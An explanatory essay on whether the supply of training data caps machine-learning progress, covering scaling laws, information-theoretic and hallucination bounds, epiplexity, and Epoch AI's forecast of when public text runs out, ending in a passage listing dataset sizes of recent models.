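# Does the supply of data limit how far machine learning can improve?

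## What it would mean for data to set a ceiling

In machine learning, engineers build a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. An email filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam, and a translation system learns from texts that exist in two languages. The resulting program is called a model. Its value depends on whether it also works on cases that were not among the examples, which *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, by Domingos, calls generalizing.

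If a model learns everything from its examples, those examples would seem to limit how good it can become. People who make this argument mean different things by it. Some mean that a given body of text contains only so much to learn. Others mean that the world will run out of text, or that the remaining text costs more than it is worth. The evidence can be good for one of these claims and poor for another.

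### What a model learns from

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn first of all from text. The training text is called the corpus. Software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) count about 0.8 English words per token in *Will we run out of data?*

The model is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. During training, the model takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training software then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. It repeats this throughout the corpus, and one full pass is called an epoch. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token.

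The error on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.02 gives an error of about 3.9. The loss is the average error over text the model has not seen, and lower is better. It cannot fall to zero because some text is inherently unpredictable. A good model can assign a probability close to 1 to the right word after "the capital of France is", but no model can reliably do so after "my sister's name is". The loss due to this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss. Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, and it grows with the number of parameters and tokens.

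The ceiling argument usually concerns learning from text, but reinforcement learning uses a different kind of material. The system tries something, a reward scores the attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. A chess program can play against itself, with the rules deciding who won. A language model can write many solutions to a programming exercise while an automatic test passes or fails each one. People still have to supply the game, the exercises and the test, but the system produces the examples during training, so their number can't be estimated from the amount of text in the world. *A Reflection on Learning from Data* (Hammoudeh, Tedmori and Obeid, 2021) describes reinforcement learning as a shift away from data and towards algorithms.

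### The maxim and its ancestors

Practitioners have a saying that data sets the upper limit of machine learning and algorithms only approach it. Its author is unknown. An undated Chinese tutorial on preparing data, *什么是机器学习里面的特征工程* ("What is feature engineering in machine learning"), describes it as a saying the whole industry repeats, and gives a version in which "data and features" set the limit. A feature is a recorded property of each example, such as the petal length of a flower.

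The closest datable precursors of the saying are two works on language. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research trained several algorithms to choose between easily confused words, such as "to", "two" and "too", using up to a billion words of text at a time when a million was usual. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, and the gains from more text were larger than the differences between algorithms. In 2009 Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google generalized the point in an essay, "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", arguing that simple models with a great deal of data tend to beat elaborate models with less. O'Reilly's *Streamlining feature engineering* later paraphrased them as saying that good features let a simple model beat a complex one, which is a claim about what each example records rather than how many examples there are.

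Neither work found a ceiling. Banko and Brill's curves had not levelled off, so they support only the conclusion that, at the corpus sizes of the day, adding text improved accuracy more than using a cleverer algorithm did. Banko and Brill did not test the maxim's further claim that a limit exists and that no algorithm can pass it.

Alexander Wissner-Gross took the idea furthest in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, where he suggested that datasets might be the key limiting factor for human-level artificial intelligence. His evidence was the timing of the most publicized advances of the previous thirty years. Quanto (2016), in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, repeats the averages of about 18 years from the key algorithm to the advance and under 3 years from the key dataset. This is suggestive, but it covers only well-known successes, and computers became enormously faster over the same decades.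 It also describes a temporary bottleneck, which ended each time somebody published the right dataset, rather than a ceiling. A module in Google's machine-learning course, updated in July 2025, teaches a more modest, practical version of the idea, that data quality affects performance more than the choice of algorithm, which is sensible advice on where a team should spend its time.

### The claim as a formula

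The argument acquired a mathematical form in 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. To the results they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the error that an ideal predictor of this text would still make. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for finite training data. A and B scale the two penalties, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly each shrinks as N or D grows.

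The published constants, E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published graph, refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original team confirmed that the constants were off because its fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding added to the error.

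With the corrected constants, one can calculate what happens when the model grows and the corpus stays the same. The calculation below starts from Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann's team built to test their results, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
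| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.909 |
| unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |
| unlimited | 14 trillion | 0 | 0.032 | 1.850 |

The model penalty melts away and the data penalty stays where it was. On 1.4 trillion tokens no number of parameters brings the loss below 1.892, and only more text lowers it further. This is the ceiling claim in its simplest form. (Because lower loss is better, the ceiling on quality appears here as a floor under the loss.)

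The algebra is sound, but the argument is much weaker as evidence. The runs used to fit the formula all stopped before the end of their first epoch, so no model saw the same text twice. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore attribute the last term to both limited text and limited training steps. A second pass over the same corpus adds steps without adding text, and the formula was never fitted to runs of that kind. To find the actual data-limited floor, the lowest loss that a training method can reach on a fixed corpus, researchers have to train on the same corpus with more and more compute.

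An unlimited model is also about as far outside the fitted range as possible. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the same formula to runs that used less compute and used it to predict runs that used more. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The size of the data penalty is uncertain too. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of about 1,293 for their estimate of B, and the unrounded 2022 constants give a penalty of 0.142 for Chinchilla's corpus, nearly double the 0.075 in the table.

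### Information, supply and cost

The strongest version is the information claim, that no method, including those not yet invented, can get more out of a given corpus. This is clearly true for some simple problems. Suppose a hospital's table records only age and blood pressure, and two patients with identical entries have different outcomes. No algorithm working from that table can predict both correctly. *Data organization limits the predictability of binary classification* (2024) makes the general point for yes-or-no predictions that transforming the existing features does not raise the upper limit on performance. In *Conjugate Learning Theory*, Qi (2026) derives a bound for neural networks, the family that includes language models, and concludes that data determines "the fundamental limit of trainability". However, trainability here concerns error on the training examples, while the ceiling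 argument is about cases the model has not seen.

The scaling law cannot show that the information claim holds for language, because its constants describe one way of training. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future approaches should try to raise the exponents. Even a small rise would greatly reduce the data penalty. If β, the data exponent, rose from 0.366 to 0.40 and B stayed the same, the penalty on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would fall from 0.075 to 0.029. That is a slightly larger drop than ten times as much text would produce under the old exponent.

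The supply claim is that developers will use up the available text. The 2022 experiments made this claim pressing by raising estimates of how much text larger models need. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, or about 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Earlier advice was to use a tenfold increase in compute to train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann's team found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by giving Chinchilla the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. By the same reckoning, a model with 1 trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion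 parameters on about 216 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues argue from such trends that public human-written text cannot sustain this growth beyond the present decade. They also report that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of stagnation from too little data at 10%. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run train it on far more tokens per parameter, and developers who are short of text can use fewer, though this takes some extra compute.

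According to the cost claim, more data exists but isn't worth buying. Companies can license archives, pay experts to write, or run new measurements, but they must also pay for the compute to train on the results. Under the scaling law, one extra token lowers the loss by about βB/D^(β+1), so a token added at 14 trillion lowers it by roughly one twenty-third as much as a token added at 1.4 trillion. A rational buyer stops when more data would cost more than the improvement is worth. That stopping point moves whenever data gets cheaper or a slightly better model becomes more valuable, although it can look like a ceiling from outside.

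Either of these claims could be true without the other. The supply of text could run out even if a better method could still learn much more from the existing text. There could also be nothing left to learn from a corpus while new text kept arriving every day.

### Fixed limits and slow progress

A model can keep improving with more data even when its curve looks flat. Under the corrected scaling law, each doubling of the text removes about 22% of the data penalty, so halving the penalty takes 6.7 times as much text. These shrinking gains look like a plateau on an ordinary graph, but under this law more text always reduces the penalty. Hammoudeh and colleagues conflated diminishing returns with a limit in 2021, when they described the returns to data as logarithmic at best and added that beyond some point more data leaves a model no better or makes it worse. Only the second claim describes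 a limit, because a logarithm keeps rising forever.

Where a limit appears, it depends on what one holds fixed. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) divides a learning curve into a part that shrinks with more examples and a constant, which is the error that remains because the chosen family of models cannot represent the truth. The scaling law can equally be read as showing a ceiling set by model size. The predicted loss for a 70-billion-parameter model with unlimited text falls no lower than 1.899, almost exactly the limit for a model of unlimited size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

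It depends on the learning method too. Diffusion language models produce text by refining a whole passage over several steps, whereas the usual kind writes from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to them and found similar exponents, but the best use of a given amount of compute was to train on 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text, with a correspondingly smaller model. The constants also change with the corpus. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the law to a different collection of web text and got an irreducible loss of about 1.87, with both exponents at 0.353.

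Where the ceiling lies depends most of all on the task. In laboratory biology, noise in the measurements caps the score that any model can achieve, and *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise* (2019) shows that this cap rises when scientists repeat the experiment and use the extra measurements. With language models, there is the further complication that better text prediction may not improve performance on a particular task. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large and varied test collection. On the exam questions, its score rose from 84% to 91% in high-school government and politics, stayed at 41% in machine learning, and fell from 37% to 32% in college mathematics. Scores on single subjects are noisy, so the fall may be chance, but gains this uneven mean that a ceiling on loss, the error in predicting text, does not directly give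 a ceiling on mathematics or any other skill.

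## What mathematical theory proves about learning from limited data

A proof can cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet, which no experiment can do. But its conclusion is guaranteed only where its assumptions hold. Several theorems limit what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. They limit different things, and the one closest to the wording of the maxim is the weakest.

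### Estimating a coin's bias

Suppose someone tosses a bent coin n times and uses the fraction of heads to estimate the probability p that it lands heads. The estimate's typical error is √(p(1−p)/n), so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many tosses. Whatever the value of p, the typical error is at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000.

No method of estimation improves on this rate. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε. An estimate of that probability that was always within ε/2 of the truth would identify the coin, but when ε is small the two possible coins produce nearly the same sequences. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily two sources can be told apart, is about 2ε² per toss here, or 2nε² for n tosses. If ε is 1/(2√n), the total is about 1/2 however large n is. Pinsker's inequality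 then implies that any guess about which coin was tossed will be wrong about a quarter of the time or more. So for every method of estimation, there is a coin for which the estimate is off by at least 1/(4√n) about a quarter of the time or more.

This lower bound is for the worst case, meaning the coin that suits the learner's method least. It assumes that the tosses are independent, that the coin stays the same and that the learner has no information except the tosses. With other assumptions, the rate can be very different. If the coin must be either fair or two-headed, ten heads in a row are almost conclusive evidence that it is two-headed, because a fair coin does that only about once in 1,024 attempts. A learner who could measure the coin's bend might need very few tosses.

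Other lower bounds apply to one learning algorithm at a time. In *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression*, Sugiyama and Uchida (2026) treat a training set as a compressed description of its source and learning as decompression. They derive lower bounds on a fixed algorithm's error and on the number of examples it needs, even when the examples are the best possible ones for that algorithm. One term in the bounds measures overfitting, which is when an algorithm fits chance features of its training examples. Another measures the mismatch between the algorithm's built-in assumptions and the task. Both terms depend on the algorithm, so a better algorithm can have a different bound, and no result of this kind can establish a limit for all methods.

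The coin bound holds for all methods, but the error in estimating p goes to zero as the tosses accumulate, so the bound doesn't limit how accurate the estimate can become. The next toss remains random even when p is known exactly. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, call this randomness aleatoric uncertainty and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better-specified model can reduce. The irreducible loss in the scaling law is the aleatoric uncertainty in text.

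The penalty for having limited data shrinks much more slowly for language than for a coin. After n tosses of a nearly fair coin, the error in the estimate adds about 1/(2n) to the loss on average, so doubling the tosses halves the penalty. Under the corrected scaling law, doubling the text reduces the penalty by only 22%. A plausible reason is that a coin has a single unknown number, while text depends on a huge number of separate facts and patterns, many of which are rare.

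### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, separate systematic facts from arbitrary ones. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because a model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can get it right without having seen that pair. A person's birthday is arbitrary, and so is what they ate for lunch last Tuesday. If a corpus neither contains an arbitrary fact nor hints at it, no algorithm can recover the fact from that corpus.

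The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, measures how much a corpus is missing without needing a list of the missing facts. It is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus, divided by the total number of mentions. For example, if a corpus contains 10,000 mentions of birthdays, and 2,000 of them are of birthdays that it mentions only once, then roughly one in five further mentions from the same source would be of a birthday that the corpus doesn't contain.

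The reasoning takes only a few lines. Pull one mention out of the 10,000 at random and treat it as a fresh arrival. It is new to the other 9,999 exactly when its birthday appears nowhere else, which is true of 2,000 of the 10,000. The estimate works for any distribution of facts, and its error shrinks at roughly the coin's rate of 1/√n. (The 20% refers to mentions, not people. Famous people get mentioned again and again, so the birthdays missing from the corpus could belong to most of the population.)

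Kalai and Vempala turned this estimate into a bound on hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods. Their argument rests on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance. In the same spirit, a calibrated language model produces each kind of statement about as often as it occurs in real text. In the example, such a model would devote about 20% of its statements about birthdays to birthdays that it has never seen. It has no basis for picking the right date, so nearly all of those statements are false. In the form that Kalai and Vempala give in their introduction, the bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

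hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

It also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true, so that the corpus doesn't favour any of them.

The corrections can be large enough to make the bound empty. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the third term is 0.82. Subtracting that from 0.20 makes the bound negative, and in this example it stays negative even with the smaller constants given in the paper's prose. The bound is informative for facts such as who ate what, where and why, which have vastly more false versions than true ones.

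Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, removed the large constant by comparing two tasks, producing true statements and recognizing them. They take a mixture of half true statements and half random errors, and classify a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. This yields

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

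Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, err_iiv is the share of statements that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is only about 0.003. When no pattern separates the right dates from the wrong ones, the classifier is wrong about half the time and the model is wrong almost always. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model, meaning a model trained only to predict text, to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

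They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. This example illustrates the problem but doesn't test the bound, because they used the DeepSeek app, whose model has had further training.

These theorems do not prove that hallucination is inevitable, a conclusion Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject. A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and a model that can look up a birthday need not have learned it. Kalai and Vempala point to GPT-4, whose further training reduced false statements but made its calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining hallucination to tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance, which makes guessing the best strategy. But admitting ignorance doesn't supply the missing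 fact, and no training method can extract a birthday from a corpus that has no trace of it.

How much more text helps depends on the kind of fact. Titles of books and articles tend to appear many times in a large corpus, so a model has no statistical reason to invent them. For other kinds of facts, new text repeats some old facts but also adds new ones that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections with a few very common items and a long tail of rare ones, a constant fraction appears exactly once however large the collection grows. In those cases, adding text does not remove the statistical reason for invention.

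### The data processing inequality

The most general argument for a ceiling comes from information theory. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information I(a; b) is the reduction in uncertainty about a that comes from learning b, or H(a) − H(a|b). Let the source be the part of the world that produced the data, and suppose that the source affects the model only through the data. Then

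I(source; model) ≤ I(source; data)

Suppose the source is a single fair coin toss and the record of it is wrong 10% of the time. The record then carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss. If training flips the recorded result 10% of the time, the model carries 0.32 bits. Even perfect training could only preserve the 0.53 bits, not increase them.

The proof calculates in two ways how much information the data and model together carry about the source. The first total is I(source; data) plus whatever the model adds, which is zero because the model came from the data alone. The second is I(source; model) plus whatever the data add, which cannot be negative. The two totals are equal, so the model cannot carry more information about the source than the data do. Random numbers used in training do not change this, because they are unrelated to the source.

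The inequality seems to rule out gains from synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produces. If one model writes text and a second model learns only from that text, all the second model's information about the source comes through the first. The second model therefore cannot carry more information about the source than the first did. Further rounds can only preserve or reduce that information, and with finite samples they will usually reduce it.

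Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, accept this conclusion for closed loops. In their own work they repeatedly trained a judge model on its previous verdicts, and it rejected more and more of an unchanging set of answers until it accepted almost none. Their reply is that successful methods don't use a closed loop. A verifier, such as a program test, also shapes the training. If S is the verifier's signal, the correct inequality is

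I(source; model) ≤ I(source; data) + I(source; S | data)

The last term is the information the signal provides about the source beyond what the data already provide. Suppose the right answer to a question is one of eight equally likely candidates and the data contain no clue. A verifier's first yes-or-no verdict on a candidate yields 0.54 bits on average, and after at most seven verdicts the learner has all 3 bits needed to identify the answer. The candidates can be random guesses, because the information comes from the verifier. Li and colleagues add that the signal has to stay independent of the model, since a judge that changes along with the model makes the loop closed again. A positive last term raises the cap but doesn't guarantee that training gets near it, so their condition is necessary but not sufficient.

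This account works well when the signal comes from a laboratory measurement or a human grader, but less well when the verifier is itself a calculation. A proof checker's verdicts follow from axioms and rules of inference, and a corpus that includes a logic textbook contains both. With unlimited compute, one could derive every verdict from the corpus, so I(source; S | data) is zero. The same holds for the rules of Go, from which programs have taught themselves to play. Yet Li and colleagues list proof checkers among the successful verifiers. The inequality still holds in these cases, so whatever improves must be something that mutual information doesn't measure.

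### Structure that calculation can create

Mutual information takes no account of the work of calculating. By its measure, a set of axioms already contains every theorem that follows from them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, set out to define information for a learner with limited compute. They begin with three statements that classical information theory supports and that practice seems to contradict:

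- Calculation without any element of chance cannot add information. Yet a pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long sequence that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, no feasible program can tell from chance.
- The order of the data makes no difference to the total information. Yet language models predict English better from left to right than backwards.
- A model trained to predict data can at best match the process that produced them. Yet a novelist can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, while a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from the clues.

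All three conflicts go away once the learner's compute is limited. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. Each one gives a description of the data in two parts, the program itself and the extra bits needed to pin down the actual data given the program's predictions. Let P* be the program with the shortest total description, the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

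where |P| is the program's length in bits, X is the data and E[…] is the average number of extra bits. The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*, and the extra bits are their time-bounded entropy. Pure noise has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("all sequences are equally likely") does as well as any other. A sequence such as 010101 has little of either. Data have high epiplexity when it takes a long program to predict them well, and changing the time limit changes how the total divides.

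Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how many bits it takes to describe the training run. The quick estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss averages 4 bits per token over a billion training tokens and ends at 3, then by this measure the model has absorbed about a billion bits of structure, or 125 megabytes. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic. A stricter method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the divergence between the two at every step, which gives an explicit code for the student. This method is typically 2 to 10 times slower. The quick estimate is usually several times larger than the strict one, but the two estimates correlated well in their experiments.

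Their clearest demonstration uses cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, with a fixed rule that updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps from random starting rows and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the model mastered quickly, so the epiplexity was low. Rule 30 produces output that looks like noise, and the loss never improved. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as compute grew, and the epiplexity was high. Each rule fits in eight bits and the starting rows were random, so the structure in rule 54's output came from the calculation, not from outside data.

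A learner with plenty of compute could ignore that structure and apply rule 54 to the row 48 times, but one with too little compute to do this has to find shortcuts, such as recognizing the shapes that travel along the row and learning what happens when they collide. In a related experiment, once compute passed a threshold, a model that worked through the steps one by one became the better predictor, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. Calculated data are therefore useful to a learner that can't redo the calculation each time it needs an answer, which would also explain why someone who knows the axioms still benefits from studying proofs.

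There is some evidence that such structure carries over to other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the final position before the moves. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and it gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity, which measures how much structure a model absorbs. After further training, the two models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the one trained with the position first was significantly more accurate at judging which side stood better and by how much. Finzi and colleagues stress that the structure a model absorbs may be irrelevant to a given task.

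The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how much epiplexity a dataset has. In experiments with models of up to 160 million parameters, trained on web text, chess games and small images, the web text had the most epiplexity. The images had the most total information but the least epiplexity, because over 99% of their information was unpredictable detail in the pixels.

None of this removes the limit for a fixed corpus. If the scaling law holds, the epiplexity of D tokens approaches a finite value as compute grows. Finzi and colleagues derive this value, which in the scaling law's notation is β/(1−β) × B × D^(1−β). With the corrected constants, the 1.4 trillion tokens of Chinchilla's corpus contain roughly 11 gigabytes of structure and about 460 gigabytes of irreducible randomness. Doubling the corpus would raise the structure by about 55%. These figures assume that the scaling law holds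 for models of unlimited size and that models are trained in the usual way. No amount of compute lets a learner recover a birthday that the corpus neither states nor implies.

### A theorem for the maxim

Qi quotes the maxim and presents the bound on trainability as its formal version. For classification, the bound takes the form

loss on the training set ≥ H(Y′|X′)

where X′ and Y′ are an input and its label drawn at random from the training set. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. Suppose the training set is the earlier hospital table, and four patients in it have identical entries, of whom three recovered and one did not. The best a model can do for them is to predict recovery with a probability of 75%, which gives an average loss of 0.56.

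The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support the maxim. Adding each patient's hospital number to the table makes every input unique. H(Y′|X′) and the bound then fall to zero, although a model that has memorized hospital numbers predicts new patients no better than before. Text resembles the table with hospital numbers because the input is everything that precedes a token, and a passage of several hundred words rarely occurs twice with different continuations. The bound is therefore close to zero for a language model with a long context, while the irreducible loss on new text is around 1.8 under the corrected scaling law.

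More data can even make the bound worse. A fifth patient with the same entries who did not recover would raise both the uncertainty and the lowest possible loss on the training set, but would also improve the estimate for future patients. A limit on how much data can improve a model should not become stricter when useful data are added.

The same reasoning, applied to the whole population of patients instead of the training set, gives the irreducible loss, which depends on what the table records about each patient and not on how many patients it contains. Qi also proves upper bounds on the gap between the loss on the training set and the loss on new cases. These bounds limit how badly a model can generalize, but supporting the maxim would require a limit on how well it can.

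### Which claim each theorem supports

None of these theorems depends on how much text exists, so none supports the supply claim. They are relevant mainly to the information claim, which is about what a given corpus can teach, and less so to the cost claim.

| Result | What it limits | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Coin bound | Accuracy from n independent observations, with no other knowledge | Cost: each further gain in accuracy takes more data, with no fixed ceiling |
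| Unseen-facts bounds (Kalai and Vempala; Kalai and colleagues) | Truthfulness of calibrated models about arbitrary facts | Information, for facts that nothing in the corpus implies |
| Data processing inequality | Information about the source in a model built from the data alone | Information, provided no outside signal enters the training |
| Epiplexity (Finzi and colleagues) | Structure that a learner with limited compute can extract | Information for a fixed corpus under one way of training; it counts against the claim that calculated data add nothing |
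| Conjugate-learning bound (Qi) | Loss on the training examples | None of the three, since they concern new cases |

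## How much text exists and when it may run out

Testing the claim that data supply limits machine learning requires estimates of how much text exists and how fast developers' use of it is growing. The best-known estimates of both come from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They published the estimates in 2022 and revised them heavily in 2024. Under the revised estimates, the largest models will be trained on as much text as the whole stock of public human-written text contains by around 2028.

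### Counting the web

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so the team estimated the size of Google's index. They took 100 words, measured how often each appeared in a large sample of the web, and looked up how many results Google reported for it. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should contain about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied widely from word to word, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The team took its counts from Google's interface for programmers. The ordinary search page shows counts about half as large, which would cut the estimate by about half.

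The average page in Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. So

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Using a range for each quantity instead of a single value, the team got a median of 510 trillion tokens and an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the number of pages.

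As a check, they also used user statistics from large platforms to estimate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. Assuming that the average user had written about as much in earlier years, they added up the years and got 3,100 trillion tokens. This total includes text behind logins, so it is an upper bound for the indexed web.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl, a web archive anyone can download, holds much less, about 130 trillion tokens. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive has over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion every month. But the crawler often returns to pages it has already saved. When the archive had about 250 billion pages, Villalobos and colleagues counted only 75 billion distinct addresses.

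The stock of text grows slowly. Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear. The team assumes the stock grows by 0 to 10% a year.

### From raw text to usable text

A lot of web text is useless for training, and there is no agreed measure of quality. The estimate counts one dataset as better than another if a model trained on it performs better at a similar size. In one experiment the team relies on, the best results came from a crawl cut to 10% of its original size, and adding back the other 90% was no better than repeating the 10%. From this and similar results, the team concludes that 10 to 40% of web text is usable after duplicates are removed.

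The next adjustment raises the estimate, because training a model on the same text again can still improve it. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could make a corpus as useful as 3 to 15 times as much fresh text. The team capped this multiplier at 5 because higher values would take an impractical number of passes.

As rough middle values, suppose that filtering keeps 20% of the 510 trillion tokens and that repetition triples the effective number. That leaves 102 trillion tokens after filtering, which repetition raises to 306 trillion. The published estimate is about 300 trillion effective tokens, meaning that a model would learn as much from the stock as from 300 trillion fresh tokens. Its 90% interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The usable stock therefore consists of roughly 100 trillion different tokens, each read several times. People who quote the 300 trillion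 figure often don't mention the repetition.

### The forecast

To estimate demand, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. Training datasets had grown 2.4 times a year, and the largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. If that continues, the time t until a single training run uses the whole stock satisfies

10 trillion × 2.4^t = 300 trillion

which gives t = ln 30 / ln 2.4, or 3.9 years. The full model combines this trend with a second projection based on how much compute developers will be able to afford. Its median is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

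The simple version makes it easy to see how much each assumption matters:

| Assumption | Years from 2024 until use reaches the stock |
|---|---|
| As above | 3.9 |
| Stock of 100 trillion tokens | 2.6 |
| Stock of 1,000 trillion tokens | 5.3 |
| Datasets grow 1.9 times a year | 5.3 |
| Datasets grow 3 times a year | 3.1 |
| Largest dataset in 2024 was 15 trillion tokens | 3.4 |
| Models overtrained by a factor of 5 | 3.0 |
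| Models overtrained by a factor of 100 | 1.3 |

Overtraining by a factor of 5 means using five times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. With the same compute, this takes about 2.2 (√5) times as much text. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter, so it was overtrained by a factor of about 11.

A tenfold error in the estimated stock of text moves the projected date of running out by only 2.6 years. The forecast is therefore more reliable than its wide intervals suggest, and finding more text wouldn't delay the shortage for long. But the date is accurate only if the assumed growth rate of datasets is right, and developers can change that rate. They have an obvious reason to do so as text gets scarce.

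After using the whole stock of text, developers could still make progress by enlarging the model while keeping the corpus fixed. The team calculates that, under the corrected scaling law, using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute this way would give the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in compute with unlimited text. Progress would slow but continue for another three to six years before a final plateau.

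In the 2022 version, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original estimate had assumed that about half of any good corpus must come from books, papers and other edited sources. Later work found that carefully filtered web pages could do better than such collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Accounting for the value of training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. *Will We Have Enough Data?*, an account of the 2022 version, also reports its forecasts of a shortage between 2030 and 2040 if developers accept unedited text, and between 2030 and 2060 for images.

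The estimate failed because researchers learned to use text they had previously dismissed, and this could happen again. But another 10- to 25-fold increase in usable text would postpone the shortage by only about three years at the same rate of growth.

### What developers have disclosed since

Epoch AI keeps a list of training datasets, which has these entries for some of the largest models with published parameters:

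| Model | Developer | Released | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 |

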